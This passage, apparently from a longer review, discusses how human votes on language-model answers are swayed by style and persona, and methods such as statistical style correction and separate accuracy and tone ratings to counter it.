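The greatest risk is that a rewrite changes what an answer claims, for example by deleting a justified caveat to sound more direct. Someone would have to check that each version makes the same claims with the same certainty, and even then the method would be unsuitable for judging condolences.

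### Correcting votes statistically

Statistical control estimates how much features such as length and tone contributed to the votes, without changing the answers, as in Arena's style-adjusted ranking. It can remove the average advantage of any feature the researchers measure, whether that advantage came from liking, apparent expertise or identification. Researchers can also apply it to votes that people have already cast. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government comparison site, warns that many effects of style are difficult to eliminate while collecting votes, and offers its data for this kind of later analysis.

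A persona is more than a list of features. Fradkin and colleagues give each model a separate term in their analysis. If a model always has the same witty persona, that term combines the effects of the persona and of any abilities they didn't measure, so subtracting it would remove both. To separate the two, researchers would need votes on the same model with different personas.

Correcting for style can also remove nearly all the useful signal. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined human preferences between descriptions of emotions, found almost no useful signal after this correction, and concluded that the preference labels mostly recorded style. But if the better descriptions also had a recognisable style, the correction would remove some of the raters' judgement of quality too.

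An outside measure can help tell these possibilities apart. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) studies about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models and compares the corrected rankings with independent tests of capability. If a correction brings a ranking closer to those tests, it has probably removed something unrelated to capability. The removed preference may still be warranted, because tests of mathematics or coding don't measure how gently a model explains a diagnosis.

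### Scoring accuracy and tone separately

Separate scores let a rater reward a kind manner without calling the answer accurate. They can limit which judgements identification affects, though they don't remove it. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), human experts judged whether each of two answers was correct, then separately judged which was better. After the researchers improved the instructions, the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%.

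Agreement alone doesn't show that raters can tell the qualities apart. In *Play Favorites* (2025), annotators agreed about logical correctness 90% of the time and about helpfulness only 68% of the time. But when corrected for chance, agreement was lower for correctness (0.31) than for helpfulness (0.47). One likely reason is that most answers were logically correct, so annotators could agree by approving nearly everything.

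The same researchers included answers they had deliberately made bad in particular respects, to catch careless annotators. A study of personas could detect a halo effect in a similar way, by checking whether a charming but false answer gets higher marks for accuracy than the same false claims in plain prose.

Giving the two tasks to different people would offer more protection. One group could check the claims without seeing the persona or its name, while another rated the tone of the original answer. This would still let a warranted preference for kindness count, but it would cost more. The people checking accuracy must also see every expression of doubt, because those are part of the content.

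Developers would still have to decide how much each score counts. They might reject any answer about a drug dose that contains a factual error, however kind it is, but could give tone most of the weight in a message to a grieving friend.
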